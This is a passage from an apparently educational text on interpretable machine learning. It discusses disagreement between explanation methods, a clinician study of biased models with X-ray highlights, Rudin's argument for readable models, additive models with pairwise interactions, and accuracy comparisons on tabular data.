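Two methods can disagree without either being wrong because, as earlier examples showed, changing the baseline or the treatment of correlated features changes the question being answered. But an applicant has no way of knowing which question the lender chose. A lender could run several methods and send the list of reasons that is easiest to defend, so a regulator should want the lender to choose and document a method before seeing the results.

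In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues try to reduce disagreement between explanation methods by training a network with an extra penalty when two methods give different results for it. This increased agreement on new data, even between some methods that were not part of the penalty, but usually made the network somewhat less accurate.

Explanations would be easier to use if they agreed more, but agreement is poor evidence that they are complete. For example, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly about Ben, but neither shows that he would still be refused without the default.

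### Do explanations improve doctors' decisions?

Even a correct explanation may not help the person who reads it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. A patient could have more than one of these.

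Each clinician first judged two cases without help. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for instance, diagnosed pneumonia whenever the patient was at least 80 years old. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations in the form of coloured highlights on the X-ray that showed which areas had influenced the model.

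Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the predictions added or subtracted.

| Predictions | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations were supposed to help clinicians notice when a model was wrong, but they recovered only an estimated 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased models (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). That range allows for a modest benefit but excludes a full recovery. With the ordinary model, explanations added about 1.5 points, which is also too small to distinguish from chance given the wide intervals.

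These were short online cases, and clinicians with a real patient might look more carefully. The highlights also show only which parts of the image influenced the prediction, not which features in those parts mattered or how they combined with the patient's other symptoms. A sentence such as "the model predicts pneumonia for every patient over 80" would have exposed the bias immediately. The result is evidence against image highlights, but weaker evidence about counterfactuals or lists of sufficient reasons.

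### The case for models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that explaining opaque models is the wrong goal when the stakes are high.

1. An explanation of an opaque model is a simpler stand-in for it.
2. If the stand-in always matched the model, nobody would need the original.
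3. If it does not always match, it is wrong about some people, and those people cannot tell.
4. When the features are meaningful, as in most credit and medical records, a readable model can usually be about as accurate.
5. People should therefore use the readable model.

The third step is strong against methods such as LIME, which fit a simple model to a complicated one, but weaker against counterfactuals. "You would have been approved with an income of £45,000" is not an approximation, and the lender can verify it by running the model once more. Much of the argument therefore depends on the fourth step, which is a claim about evidence.

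Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. On records from Broward County, Florida, a short list of rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. Anyone who reads the rules can see that they treat men and women differently and can object to that.

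Even a readable model leaves some questions about causes open. A 19-year-old man with five earlier offences meets both the first rule and the last, but the list stops at the first. His age and sex therefore preempt his record, just as Ben's default preempts his income and debt in the sequential program. Because the model is readable, the man can at least see this for himself.

### Additive models with pairwise terms

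Additive models with pairwise terms are a readable alternative that allows for some interaction. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) introduced a method for training them in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, and the later pneumonia model was of this kind. The score is

score = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here β₀ is a constant, each fᵢ is a curve one can plot for a single feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid of values for a pair of features. The program searches for the few pairs that improve the predictions most. To get a probability, it passes the total through a fixed S-shaped function.

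The lending rule fits this form with only two terms:

score = LD + R, and the lender refuses anyone who scores at least 1.

Ana scores 1 and Ben scores 2, which is easier to interpret than any of Ben's earlier scores. He is one point over the limit. Removing the default or fixing his income would still leave him with 1, so he has to do both. The −1 for all three problems, which was needed in Harsanyi's formula to avoid counting two refusals, disappears because a score can go above 1 even though a decision cannot. The model also adds up every term for every applicant, so no factor preempts another and it is clear which ones the lender considered.

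However, one can write the same model in more than one way. For instance,

LD = 1/4 + (L − 1/2)/2 + (D − 1/2)/2 + (L − 1/2)(D − 1/2).

The left side has a single term, for the pair. The right side has separate effects for income and debt plus a smaller joint effect, but the two sides are equal for every applicant. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) proposes moving as much as possible from the pair terms to the single-feature terms, which gives a unique answer for a given distribution of applicants. If each problem affects half the applicants, independently of the other, that answer is the right side. Ana would then see separate penalties for income and debt, although neither would matter without the other. This form may therefore be a bad choice for her letter, even if it suits a statistician.

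### How much accuracy readable models give up

*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) compared one such model, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), with three common alternatives. Random forests and XGBoost combine many decision trees and are hard to read. The numbers are AUCs, so higher is better.

| Task | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
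| Income above $50,000 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Breast cancer | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Customers leaving a phone company | 0.849 | 0.824 | 0.828 | 0.852 |
| Credit card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The EBM came first or tied for first on all five tasks. But logistic regression, which has no interactions unless someone adds them, was within 0.003 of it on four of them. Those four are a weak test of whether pairwise terms are enough, because there was little to gain from interactions of any size.

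A larger comparison had a similar result. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven kinds of additive model and seven other common models on 20 datasets. They tuned all the models extensively, with 68,500 training runs in total, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability on tabular data.

Opaque models have also improved. *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version of TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on millions of artificial tables, that clearly outperformed tuned tree models on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Many medical studies are that size, so a hospital may now face a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that did not exist in 2019. The result does not apply to large lenders, which have far more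 records.

People do not necessarily make better decisions with a model they can read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the weights of a model with only two features were better at anticipating its predictions, but they did not follow it more closely when that would have helped. People who saw the weights were also worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted them.

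This weakens the claim that readable models make their users better at catching errors in single cases. It does not weaken the case for having specialists study the whole model before anyone relies on it, as Caruana and colleagues did, or for using a readable model to show applicants why a lender refused them.

### Interactions among three or more features

The main objection to stopping at pairs is that some tasks depend on groups of more than two features. But for yes-or-no decisions about three yes-or-no features, a pairwise score with a cut-off can reproduce all but two of the 256 possible rules. The exceptions are refusing everyone with an odd number of problems and refusing everyone with an even number.

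No model made only of constants, single features and pairs of features can apply the odd rule. In any such model, the scores of the four applicants with one or three problems have the same total as the scores of the four with none or two, because each term appears equally often in both totals. To refuse only the first four, the model would have to score each of them higher than each of the others, which would make their total higher.

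No lender would want that rule, but the result covers only which side of a cut-off each applicant falls on. Matching exact probabilities can require a term for all three features together, and with more features, pairs cannot reproduce many more rules.

Images and text are harder still. A single pixel or a pair of pixels means almost nothing, so a list of pairwise terms for an X-ray would be inaccurate and unreadable. Words mean more by themselves, but four words together can lead a language model to the wrong answer, as in the trolley puzzle. Rudin does not recommend pairwise models for such data. One alternative is a network that classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of training images, so that a user can see, for example, which bird's beak it scored as similar. The user still has to trust the network's measure of similarity, which is not readable.

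A lender that receives bank statements and letters from employers could use a language model to extract a few facts, such as income, debts and missed payments, and a pairwise model to make the decision from those facts. The applicant could then check the facts and follow the arithmetic. If the language model misread a bank statement, the pairwise model's explanation would not show why, but the applicant could see that the figure was wrong and dispute it.
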